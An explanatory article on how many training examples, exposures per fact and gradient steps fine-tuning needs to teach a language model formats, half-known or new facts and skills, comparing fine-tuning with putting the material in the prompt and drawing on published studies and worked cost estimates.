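# How many examples fine-tuning needs to teach a language model something new

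## Examples, exposures and gradient steps: the basic terms

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers use it to make a model answer in a particular form, add facts the model lacks, or improve its performance on some task. There is no simple answer to how many examples this takes, partly because researchers count different things. Some count the examples in the training file, some count how many times a given fact appeared during training, and others count the updates to the model.

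A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, also called parameters. A small open model today has a few billion weights.

### What pretraining leaves, and what one gradient step does

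Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The weights start as random numbers, and the training procedure adjusts them over a huge body of text to make the token that actually came next more probable. Factual knowledge builds up as a by-product. An exposure is one appearance of a fact in the training data, in any wording. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of exposures in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, an open model, at 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and inserted passages about invented entities, in most runs ten times at intervals of 100 updates. In the 7-billion model, the log-probability of the correct phrase jumped after each exposure, then fell as the model trained on other text. Part of each gain remained, so the gains accumulated over repeated exposures.

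A model starts fine-tuning knowing some facts well, others weakly and others not at all. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) trained eight models of 172 to 432 million parameters on Wikipedia and estimated how often each fact in a multiple-choice test had appeared there. The models answered 79% to 89% of the questions correctly when the fact had appeared at least 1,024 times, and 26% to 33% when it was rarer. *LMEnt* (2025) traced facts back to the pretraining text and found that how often a fact appeared did not by itself determine whether a model learned or lost it.

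Fine-tuning uses the same kind of update as pretraining. A loss function measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the training example. The gradient gives, for each weight, the direction and rate at which a small change in that weight would raise the loss. A gradient step moves all the trainable weights a little the other way:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number, such as 0.0002, that sets the length of the step. Most optimisers in use also blend in the gradients of recent steps.

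Suppose the example is a question about a fact and the right answer is a single token. The model computes a score for every candidate token and converts the scores into probabilities. *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) derives that a gradient step pushes the right token's score up with a strength of one minus its current probability, and pushes every other token's score down in proportion to that token's probability. The upward push is 0.9 when the right token's probability is 10%, but only 0.01 when it is 99%, so showing the same example again at that point changes very little.

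A model uses the same weights to answer every question, so a gradient step on one question also changes its answers to others. Ren (2025) tracked this effect in models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. Rewordings of a trained answer at first gained probability along with it, but later lost probability as the exact trained wording took up a growing share of the total.

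### The loss in supervised fine-tuning, and the other methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) works on pairs of a prompt *x* and a given answer *y*. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, states its loss as the negative log-probability of the answer given the prompt. Token by token, for one pair, that is

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

To calculate the loss, we take the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave each token of the given answer after the prompt and the tokens before it, add these logarithms up and reverse the sign. If an answer has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. If the model had given both tokens a probability of 1, the loss would be zero. Prompt tokens normally do not count towards the loss, and *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised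 Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) also excludes them.

This loss rewards only the probability that the model assigns to exactly those tokens in that order. It gives no credit for an equally good answer worded differently, and it rewards a false answer in the training file as much as a true one. During training, the model predicts each token from the earlier tokens in the training example, not from tokens it generated itself, so the loss never scores a complete answer that the model wrote.

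Trainers usually group examples into batches and take one step per batch, using the average of the examples' gradients. An epoch is one full pass through the training set. Larger batches give a less noisy estimate of the gradient. In the analysis in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the best step length at first grows roughly in proportion to batch size and then levels off, after which larger batches help less and less.

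LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model by freezing its original weights and training small added matrices. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) add the product BA to a frozen weight matrix W, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. The inner dimension they share is called the rank. A square matrix 4,096 wide has 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 pair for it has 131,072, under 1% as many. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on some of the matrices, and the file saved for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

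In-context learning puts facts or worked examples in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so they affect its answers only while they are in the prompt. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, about invented facts. Under lenient grading, it answered 4% of the questions correctly without the relevant fact in its prompt and 91% with it.

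Two other methods change the weights, but they don't train the model to copy example answers. Preference optimisation trains on pairs of answers, one marked better, with a loss that falls as the better answer becomes more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or a person scores them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more likely.

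### Three counts

Take an invented case. A company wants to teach a model 500 facts. It writes each fact in 10 wordings, trains for 3 epochs and uses batches of 20. There are 500 × 10 = 5,000 distinct examples. The model meets each fact 10 times per epoch, so 30 times in all. Each epoch takes 5,000 ÷ 20 = 250 gradient steps, and the whole run takes 750. As long as every example states one fact,

exposures per fact = wordings × epochs

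gradient steps = facts × wordings × epochs ÷ batch size

The same 30 exposures can go with very different values of the other two counts.

| Training run for 500 facts | Distinct examples | Exposures per fact | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 wordings, 3 epochs, batches of 20 | 5,000 | 30 | 750 |
| 10 wordings, 3 epochs, batches of 100 | 5,000 | 30 | 150 |
| 1 wording, 30 epochs, batches of 20 | 500 | 30 | 750 |
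| 30 wordings, 1 epoch, batches of 20 | 15,000 | 30 | 750 |

Sample efficiency means how well a method learns from a given number of examples, but the table shows that this definition is loose. If the third run taught the facts as well as the first, it would be ten times as efficient when measured by examples, but no more efficient when measured by exposures or steps. The second run takes fewer steps only because each step processes five times as much text. The same distinction applies to published results. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) pretrained OLMo 1B to slightly better loss in 43% fewer gradient steps than the original run by increasing the batch size during training. Taking fewer steps is useful on parallel hardware, but it doesn't mean the model needed 43% less data.

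In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) used LoRA to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the identifier codes of 800 medical terms. They trained on five phrasings of the question per term, in batches of 32, so one epoch was 4,000 examples, 125 gradient steps and 5 exposures per fact. After 20 epochs, or 100 exposures per fact, the share of codes learned had risen from 2.8% to 71.9%.

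Christoph and colleagues treat sample efficiency as a curve that gives the chance of correct recall after a given number of exposures. They argue against looking for a single exposure at which a fact becomes "learned", since a model may answer correctly at one moment and wrongly after more training, or guess well from related facts. The curve they fitted to a Llama model with 360 million parameters puts the chance of correct recall at about 34% after a fact has appeared 10 times in the pretraining text, 49% after 100 times and 62% after 1,000. The curve rises gradually, without a threshold, but the fit is rough, and the model actually scored 85% on facts with 1,024 or more appearances.

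### Four things one may want to teach

A **format** is a way of laying out an answer, such as a fixed set of headings or a final line with the result. A **half-known fact** is one the model sometimes gives when sampled repeatedly, but not as its most likely answer; researchers call this latent knowledge. A **new fact** is one that was not in the model's earlier training data, such as a price from last week's list. A **skill** is a procedure that should work on inputs outside the training set, such as solving equations.

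Facts and formats recur at different rates within one dataset. If all 5,000 examples of the invented company end with the same closing line, the model sees that line 15,000 times in a run that shows each fact 30 times. This repetition gives formats an advantage, though models don't learn every format-like habit quickly. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on long worked solutions and measured how often it finished its reasoning before reaching the length limit. After one epoch the rate was only 24%, and even 51,200 different examples, each seen once, did not make stopping reliable. With 32 epochs the rate approached 89%.

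Before training, a model gives half-known facts a higher probability than new ones. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi sampled their model 50 times on each term before training and counted a code as latent knowledge if it came up at least once. The model learned those codes in 2.9 epochs on average and the others in 11.4, or roughly 15 exposures against 57. The second average is probably too low, because the model still got about 30% of the codes in that group wrong when training stopped. One possible reason for the gap is that each example can raise an answer's score by only a limited amount in a gradient step, and new facts need a larger rise. If the other scores stay fixed, raising an answer's probability from 10% to 50% takes a rise of 2.2 in its score, while raising it from one in a million to 50% takes 13.8.

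An exposure is harder to define for a skill, because no single item repeats. Two hundred solved equations count as 200 exposures to "solving equations" only if they cover the variety of equations that will come up later. Researchers also dispute whether fine-tuning teaches skills at all, since according to the superficial alignment hypothesis, models learn them almost entirely during pretraining.

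So no single number of examples fits all four. A file of 1,000 question-and-answer pairs, each about a different new fact, may be plenty to teach a model the format of the answers but fail to teach it the facts, because it sees each fact only once per epoch.

### Reading a learning curve

A learning curve plots performance against the amount of training. The horizontal axis may show any of the three counts, and using a logarithmic scale can change the curve's shape considerably. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) injected invented facts into the pretraining of small models in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, and accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. On a linear axis, such a curve seems to flatten early, although each doubling of exposures still brings a similar gain.

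A flat stretch can also come before a model learns any facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a 44-million-parameter model from scratch on made-up biographies. Its loss fell fast at first, as it learned which birthplaces and employers were common overall, then plateaued for a long time before the model began to link individual people to their details. The plateau was at the loss expected of an ideal model that has learned the overall statistics but nothing about any individual, so only a loss below that level is evidence that a model has learned about individuals. The plateau's length grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. A pretrained model need not go through this delay. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi saw their fastest gains in epoch 2 for half-known codes and epoch 4 for the rest.

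The vertical axis can be just as misleading. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi plotted the first epoch at which the model got each code right, so their curve can't fall even if the model later forgets some codes. Chang and colleagues plotted log-probability at every step, and their curve rose and fell in a sawtooth pattern.

Different measures can also move in opposite directions. In Kopiczko and colleagues' runs on Olmo3-7B, with the number of steps fixed at 51,200, repeating fewer examples more times pushed the training loss towards zero but raised the loss on held-out examples. Average accuracy on hard mathematics and science questions rose from 17% with one epoch to 39% with 32, even though this pattern of losses is the textbook sign of overfitting. The held-out loss measures how closely the model predicts someone else's solution word for word, whereas the benchmarks score only the final answer,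 which a model can't give if it never stops reasoning.

With facts, the split usually runs the other way, and the training loss overstates what the model has learned. O'Neill and colleagues taught Qwen3 models invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, and then asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict grading required the right conclusion, while lenient grading also accepted an answer that merely stated the fact. When training repeated one statement in two fixed formats, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points above strict ones at both 4 and 8 billion parameters. Extending the training to 192 steps kept recall high but did not consistently improve the models' ability to use the facts. A model can also fail to recall a fact even though the fact's statement remains more probable than it was before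 training. After Qwen3-4B had learned twenty facts one after another in this way, it failed every question about an earlier fact in 54 cases. In the median case, the statement of that fact kept 69% of its original gain in log-probability.

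## Deciding whether to use the prompt or the weights

Before training a model, it helps to ask it the same questions with and without the missing facts or a few worked examples in its prompt. The run without them shows whether the model already knew the answers. If it answers correctly only with the added text, it lacked information, not ability, and the remaining choice is whether to keep that information in the prompt or the weights. Qwen3-4B answered correctly when its prompt included the invented facts from O'Neill and colleagues' study.

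A failed test is harder to interpret. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,899 expert-written tasks on unfamiliar material, such as deciding a case under the laws of a fictional country. The prompts contained everything needed and averaged 10,400 tokens. Ten leading models of the time solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%; newer models may do better. Without the supplied text, one model solved fewer than 1%. The models usually couldn't apply the information they were given, and Dou and colleagues attribute many of the failures to models ignoring parts of the text. Fine-tuning on the same text probably wouldn't fix this. A model that can't apply a rule in its prompt needs to be trained on worked cases or replaced with a stronger model.

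A pattern in the example answers can also make the test misleading. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) covers eight simple tasks in which the example answers were all the same or ran in sequence, like 1, 2, 3, but the correct final answer broke the pattern. OLMo3-7B tended to continue the pattern, and its accuracy on letter counting stayed near 0% throughout pretraining. OLMo3-32B did the actual task more often, though not reliably. The example answers given to a small model should therefore not follow a pattern.

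### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

A model that uses a fact well from its prompt may use it badly after learning it by fine-tuning. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented material with putting the same material in its prompt. They fine-tuned for 200 to 1,000 steps in batches of 8 or 16. With the largest datasets, they put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, partly because the model did worse as the prompt grew. They counted a question as correct if the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones.

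One dataset, of 3,600 short descriptions of fictional celebrities, came from earlier work on the reversal curse, the failure of models trained on "A is B" to answer questions about B. For the celebrities in the test, the name always came before the description in training, and the test gave the description and offered four names. With the dataset in its prompt, the model scored almost perfectly. After fine-tuning it scored near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it always chose names it had been trained to produce. The score therefore reflects a strong preference for those names as well as a failure to link descriptions to the right names, and it may understate how much the model had stored.

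The gap was smaller on a set of 100 comparisons between nonsense things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", where the test asked for the reversed statement. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the nonsense words made the long prompt harder to use. When they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, the prompted model's score fell substantially, which supports this explanation.

Another dataset had 69 syllogisms, pairs of statements like "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" from which a conclusion follows. The fine-tuned model picked the right conclusion more often than chance, but the prompted model did much better. Word association may explain the fine-tuned model's partial success, because a model trained on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may assign a high probability to "All X include Z" without using any logic. This association fails for most kinds of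 syllogism.

The richest dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles. It kept the real relations between categories but replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. The prompted model did better than the fine-tuned one on rewordings of trained facts, and its lead was larger on reversals and syllogisms. It had almost no advantage when the articles gave only a category's parent and the model had to infer the rest.

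This dataset also produced two exceptions to the general result. First, the fine-tuned model scored above chance on reversals, although it had failed completely on reversals about the celebrities. Related facts may give it another way to reach the answer, since a model that has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings can associate eagles with birds. Second, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse on syllogisms with the material in its prompt than after fine-tuning. The advantage of prompting depends on how well the model can use a long prompt.

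Lampinen and colleagues also tested an invented procedure for transforming formulas, similar to taking a derivative. In-context learning worked better than fine-tuning when there were few examples. Adding more examples to the prompt changed little, while fine-tuning kept improving as the number of distinct examples rose.

To improve fine-tuning, they first had a model read the training material in its prompt and write out what follows from it, including rewordings and reversals of single sentences, and conclusions that link one document to the others. They then fine-tuned on the original material plus these inferences. Fine-tuning now scored close to prompting on the celebrity test and better than prompting on many of the category tests. Making each sentence of the enlarged dataset a separate training example also helped. When a document states a fact several times, the earlier versions make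 the later ones easy to predict, so the later ones produce only small updates to the weights.

Training on written inferences helps only with the facts those inferences cover. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) repeated the method with Gemini 2.5 Flash, this time requiring the model to write out its answers. On a second set of facts, for which they had generated no inferences, the model did no better than after ordinary fine-tuning. So the training stores extra conclusions, but it doesn't teach the model to draw new ones from other facts in its weights.

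Reinforcement learning did better on this point. Chaudhry and colleagues rewarded the model for reaching right answers after reasoning in writing about what it had learned. It then scored almost as well on the syllogisms as it did with the material in the prompt, and the improvement carried over to the second set. On questions that required reversing a fact, it still did much worse than it did with the material in the prompt. It could suggest candidate answers and check each one, but its checks were often wrong.

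### Learning a pattern from many samples

The tests so far mostly measure how well a model draws conclusions from stated facts. The results change when the material is many samples of one pattern. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) used formal languages, each defined by a small grammar that generates strings of symbols. They invented the grammars, so no model could have seen the languages in pretraining. They tested 18 open models of 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, giving each between 1 and 1,024 strings, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning for up to 50 epochs. They scored each method at its best number of epochs or repetitions.

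Ghosh and colleagues tested whether a model gave new valid strings higher probabilities than invalid strings that differed from valid ones by a single edit. The score is the chance that a random valid string gets a higher probability than a random invalid one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Comparing only the probabilities that the two versions give to valid strings would be misleading, since one version may give invalid strings higher probabilities too.

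Every model scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512. With 32 strings in the prompt, the most that fits in every model's context, the average score ranged from 0.59 for the Llama-3 family to 0.78 for Qwen. With the same number of strings, most models scored higher from fine-tuning than from the prompt, and the gap grew with more strings. Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B had similar results from both methods. When the test language had one to five grammar rules changed from the one taught, the two methods did about equally well, and both did well only when a single rule was changed.

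Model size made almost no difference to fine-tuning. Larger models were often better at learning from the prompt, but in some families a smaller one did best, and Llama-2-7B beat the newer Llama-3.1-8B. The choice of symbols also affected in-context learning more than fine-tuning. Qwen-2.5-7B scored lowest in context when the strings used tokens it had rarely seen in pretraining, though the grammar was the same. Repeating strings in the prompt made results worse, whereas extra epochs of training improved them.

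These findings are compatible with those of Lampinen and colleagues. Fine-tuning adjusts a model to whatever recurs across hundreds of examples, while a prompt lets it connect particular statements. However, Ghosh and colleagues tested only base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. They also updated all the weights, so LoRA might give different results.

Many earlier comparisons were harder to interpret because they set a large prompted model against a much smaller fine-tuned one. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) instead prompted and fine-tuned the same OPT models, of 125 million to 30 billion parameters, with the same 16 examples. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On test sentences designed to defeat simple word matching, fine-tuning led by about 10 percentage points at 6.7 billion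 parameters, and the methods were level at 30 billion. Results varied widely with the choice of examples. The OPT models could read only 2,048 tokens, so 32 examples from one dataset did not fit in the prompt.

### Measuring both routes in bits

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, propose a common unit for the two routes. A model that gives the right answer probability p needs −log₂ p bits to encode it, which is 1 bit at 50% and 3 bits at 12.5%. The value of a piece of text is the number of bits it saves on later questions, whether the text is in the prompt or the model has trained on it. On average,

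bits saved = bits stored + prior correction − decoding loss

In symbols, with Q for the answer and Z for the memory that the model builds from the text,

E[saving] = I(Q; Z) + KL(P(Q) ‖ p₀) − E[KL(P(Q|Z) ‖ p(Q|Z))]

The memory Z is either the model's internal record of the prompt or its fine-tuned weights. P is the true probabilities, p₀ is the original model's predictions, and p is its predictions with the memory. I(Q; Z) is the information that the memory contains about the answer. KL(a ‖ b) is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes drawn from a using a code designed for b. The prior correction is what a model gains by learning the usual form and frequency of answers. Even a text with no information about the particular question can supply it, which is how Chlon and Huang explain why examples with random labels can still help. The decoding loss is how far the model's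 predictions fall short of the best ones possible with the same memory.

For example, a question might have eight equally likely answers. If the original model gives each a probability of 1/16 and the other half goes to answers in the wrong form, encoding the right answer takes 4 bits. A text that states the answer supplies 3 bits by singling out one of the eight, and correcting the form saves 1 more. If the model then gives the right answer a probability of only 50%, encoding it still takes 1 bit, which is the decoding loss. The total saving is 3 + 1 − 1 = 3 bits.

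The equation follows from the definitions, so experiments can't refute it, but the limits on its terms lead to predictions. A transformer keeps the whole prompt as long as it fits in the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can read at once. In that case, fine-tuning on the same text can beat the prompt by at most the prompt's decoding loss. Once the text is longer than the window, the prompt can't hold the rest, and fine-tuning can overtake it with enough data.

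Weights have a limit too, but it hardly matters for a few facts. They can hold at most the number of trainable weights times the bits in each. A rank-16 LoRA pair for one matrix, with 131,072 numbers of 16 bits each, can hold 2.1 million bits, while encoding 600 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000 takes at most about 10,300 bits. The difficulty is getting training to store the facts in a form the model can use.

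Chlon and Huang first tested these predictions on a transformer with only 104,194 parameters, trained on regression problems for which they could calculate every term. Fine-tuning overtook the prompt at 128 examples with a window of 8 examples, and at 256 with a window of 16. When all the examples fitted in the window, every fine-tuning schedule they tried made the model's predictions worse. They also tested TabPFN, a model for tables, and two networks for three-dimensional vision. Across all four models, the limits alone were enough to determine which method was better in 61 of 160 cases, and the measured results agreed in all 61.

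The largest language model in the comparison of prompting with fine-tuning was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters and a window of 1,024 tokens. Each test gave it 8 tokens from a passage and measured how many bits per token it needed for the next 24 (fewer is better). The ranges cover four passages of each length.

| Passage | In the prompt | 1 epoch | 4 epochs | 16 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 0.62–1.92 | 5.44–6.64 | 2.91–4.46 | 0.23–0.36 |
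| 4,096 tokens | 5.16–5.52 | 4.70–5.32 | 2.44–2.96 | 0.30–0.39 |

The short passage fitted in the context window, and fine-tuning took more than four epochs to beat the prompt. Only the last 960 tokens of the long passage fitted, and four epochs were enough to beat the prompt. These results measure verbatim recall, which O'Neill and colleagues found to be well ahead of the ability to use a fact. The epoch counts are also unlikely to hold for current models, which are far larger.

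Nobody can calculate the terms exactly for ordinary documents, so Chlon and Huang also provide a test that runs both versions on new questions and stops once the difference in bits is convincing. On GPT-2, the test picked the better version in 61,948 of 64,000 runs, picked the worse one in 4, and reached no decision in the rest.

### What limits long prompts

Accuracy often stops rising before the context window is full. In *AdapShot* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 76% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a science test, with 256 examples in the prompt and 73% with 512. It ran out of memory at 1,024. Qwen2.5-7B also peaked at 256 examples on a different task. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports a sharp drop beyond 900 examples, even in larger models. In that study, three examples in the prompt worked as well as fine-tuning on 5,000, but only fine-tuning kept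 improving with more data.

Ghosh and colleagues looked for the point where more examples stop helping. They compared the loss on new strings with the loss on strings already in the prompt, which a model could copy. In Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have context windows of 128,000 tokens, the two losses met and later rose together in prompts of up to about 77,000 tokens.

*Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) notes that models may miss information in the middle of a long prompt, and that using the most examples doesn't always give the best result. Choosing examples carefully reduces the number needed. In *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners* (2022), in-context learning with 18 well-chosen examples beat fine-tuning, and the gains usually levelled off at 100 or 300 examples. But Ghosh and colleagues point out that the study used larger models for prompting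 than for fine-tuning.

### The cost of twenty facts

Suppose a company wants a model to know twenty facts of 30 tokens each. In the prompt they add 600 tokens to every request. For fine-tuning, assume 24 training examples per fact, or 480 in all. If each example has 50 tokens and training lasts three epochs, the model processes 72,000 tokens. A training token takes roughly three times the computation of a prompt token, because working out the gradients takes about twice as much work as running the model. So the training costs as much computation as reading 216,000 prompt tokens:

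216,000 ÷ 600 = 360 requests

By this count, fine-tuning breaks even after 360 requests, which a busy service may receive within minutes. But the count leaves out most of the work. Someone has to write and check the 480 examples, test the new model for damage to its other abilities, and repeat all this when a fact changes. Updating a fact in the prompt means editing one line. Many services can also store the processed form of a prompt's fixed opening and reuse it, so fine-tuning takes many more requests to break even.

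Putting twenty facts in the prompt is usually better than fine-tuning on them, especially if the facts change or the model has to combine them. Fine-tuning becomes a good option when the facts are stable and the number of requests is very large, or when the context window has little room. It also suits learning a pattern from hundreds of examples, as with the formal languages.

Putting 20,000 facts in the prompt would take 600,000 tokens, more than four times the context window of Llama-3.1-8B, and fine-tuning the model on them would take 480,000 training examples. A search program avoids both by adding only the relevant facts to each prompt. If a question needs two facts, the prompt grows by 60 tokens. This works less well for questions that depend on a large share of the facts at once.

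A team can also do both, for example by fine-tuning a model on a task and still putting recent examples in its prompt. But ordinary fine-tuning can make a model worse at using those examples. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on translation. When the prompt contained an example very similar to the sentence being translated, the models given ordinary fine-tuning did worse than the original models.

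Including randomly chosen examples in the training prompts made this worse, and the models then gained almost nothing from a related example. Models trained only with closely related examples could still use the prompt, but they translated worse when no similar example was available and were more likely to copy blindly. Malu and colleagues got the most consistent results by mixing related and unrelated examples, both within single prompts and across the training set. The mixture also did well when they trained models to write database queries.

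## Teaching a fact: what the model already knows and how many exposures it needs

Before writing training examples, it helps to check how well the model already knows each fact, because partly known facts take far fewer exposures to teach than new ones.

### Grading facts before training

Asking a model each question once is a poor test, because the answer can change with the wording of the prompt, and with chance if the program samples. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, devised a procedure that collects 170 answers to each question. They used it on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, with short questions that have a single right answer:

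1. Write ten prompts, each with four solved questions of the same kind before the question itself, so that the model sees what form the answer should take.
2. With each prompt, record the greedy answer, which comes from taking the most probable token at every step.
3. With each prompt, also sample 16 answers at random.
4. Compare all the answers with the right one and give the fact one of four grades.

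| Grade | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Right with all ten prompts | Any | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Right with some prompts | Any | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | Always wrong | Right at least once | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | Always wrong | Always wrong | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

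Latent knowledge corresponds to the weakly known grade. Of the 81,700 questions in the training data, about a quarter were highly known and a third unknown. Grading 500 facts this way takes 85,000 short answers, which a small model can generate with little compute.

Repeated sampling can still miss what a model knows. If the model gives the right answer 2% of the time, the chance that 50 independent samples all miss it is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so more than a third of such facts would be graded as unknown. With 160 samples, the chance falls to 4%. As a rule of thumb, if none of n samples is right, one can be 95% confident only that the model gives the right answer less than 3/n of the time, which is 6% for 50 samples and about 2% for 160.

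The sampling temperature also matters, and a temperature of 1 is better for finding facts the model knows only weakly than the 0.5 that Gekhman and colleagues used. Temperature is a number by which the program divides the model's scores before it turns them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while 0.5 squares them and rescales them to add up to one. If the right answer is a single token with a probability of 2%, and one wrong token has the other 98%, a temperature of 0.5 reduces the 2% to 0.04%. Even 160 samples would then miss the right answer 94% of the time.

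The opposite error is to count a lucky guess as knowledge. If a question has 20 plausible answers and the model picks among them at random, 50 samples will include the right one 92% of the time. In Gekhman and colleagues' data, only 5% of questions asking which country something is in were classified as unknown, compared with 53% of those asking where a person was born. The model may know more about countries, but guessing probably accounts for part of the difference. The problem is smaller for long codes and unusual names, which a model is unlikely to guess.

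Gekhman and colleagues checked their grades in two ways. They reviewed 100 answers that the program had marked wrong because they did not exactly match the right answer. Ninety were wrong, and the other ten reworded the right answer or were more or less specific than it. The researchers also fine-tuned the model on other facts and then asked it the test questions in the unknown group. The model got at most 3.2% of them right, so it had known few of those facts. This share was higher when they used fewer than ten prompts for grading.

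### What happens when a model learns unknown facts

Gekhman and colleagues built the grades to test a worry, common at the time, that training a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to make things up. They made training sets of 6,142 questions with different shares of unknown facts, and updated all the weights of PaLM 2-S for 50 epochs in batches of 128. Each fact had one question wording, so the model saw it once per epoch. A full run took about 2,400 gradient steps.

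The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on the test questions, which were all about facts outside the training set, peaked after 5 to 10 epochs. By then it had learned most of the known facts in the training set but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 epochs it answered every training question correctly, including those about unknown facts, but it had become worse at answering the test questions. The results for four training sets, each made up of facts of one grade, show this decline.

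| Facts in the training set | All test questions, best epoch | All test questions, after 50 epochs | Highly known test facts, best epoch | Highly known test facts, after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Training on unknown facts until the model had learned them all cost it more than 40% of the highly known facts in the test. The damage came from learning these facts, since their mere presence in the file did little. At the best epoch, removing the unknown facts from a mixed training set made almost no difference, but after 50 epochs the model without them did clearly better. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the mixed runs with a fitted line:

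test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned to answer, and U is the share made up of unknown facts it has learned to answer. Learning an unknown fact did about as much harm as learning a known one did good. Both effects were less than half as large on kinds of question absent from the training data.

The best training set contained maybe-known facts. At the best epoch, training on it gave 70% accuracy on other maybe-known facts, compared with 60% after training on highly known facts. Training on facts that the model could retrieve only with some prompts apparently made it better at retrieving others like them. Gekhman and colleagues also took a training set that was half unknown facts and replaced the answers to those facts with "I don't know". The model then left over 40% of the test questions unanswered, but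 its accuracy on the rest stayed at 62% through all 50 epochs.

Gekhman and colleagues concluded that models get most of their factual knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use it. Their results show that adding new facts is slow and makes the model lose some correct answers, but not that it is impossible, since the model learned all of the new facts in 50 exposures. The study covers only one model, and it tested the trained facts only in their original wording. It counts any lost answer as a hallucination, whether the model has lost the fact or still stores it and answers wrongly. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) rebuilt the experiment and treats the loss as forgetting.

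### Exposures for half-known and unknown codes

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 codes from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard list of medical signs and symptoms in which ataxia, for example, has the code HP:0001251. They left out terms that never appear in the curated literature. The model had learned 71.9% of the codes when training stopped after 20 epochs.

Codes with latent knowledge took about 15 exposures on average, against 57 for the others. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also divided the first group by how often the right code came up in the 50 samples, which they drew at temperature 1. The stronger the latent knowledge, the faster the learning:

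| Right answers in 50 samples before training | Mean epochs to learn | Mean exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1.0 | 5 |
| 1 to 4 | 3.4 | 17 |
| None | 11.4 | 57 |

By the end, the model had learned 98.4% of the codes with latent knowledge and 69.7% of the others. Together with the overall figure, these percentages imply that only about 60 of the 800 codes had latent knowledge, so the average of 15 exposures comes from a small group. The group without latent knowledge also includes codes that the model partly knew, because 50 samples miss many codes that the model gives only 1% or 2% of the time. Codes that the model didn't know at all probably took more exposures than the average for that group.

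More importantly, the average of 57 exposures is probably too low, because more than 200 of the codes were still unlearned when the experiment ended at 20 epochs. Averages of this kind usually count such codes as if the model had learned them in the last epoch. If each actually needed 40 epochs, the mean would rise from 11.4 to about 17.5 epochs, or 87 exposures.

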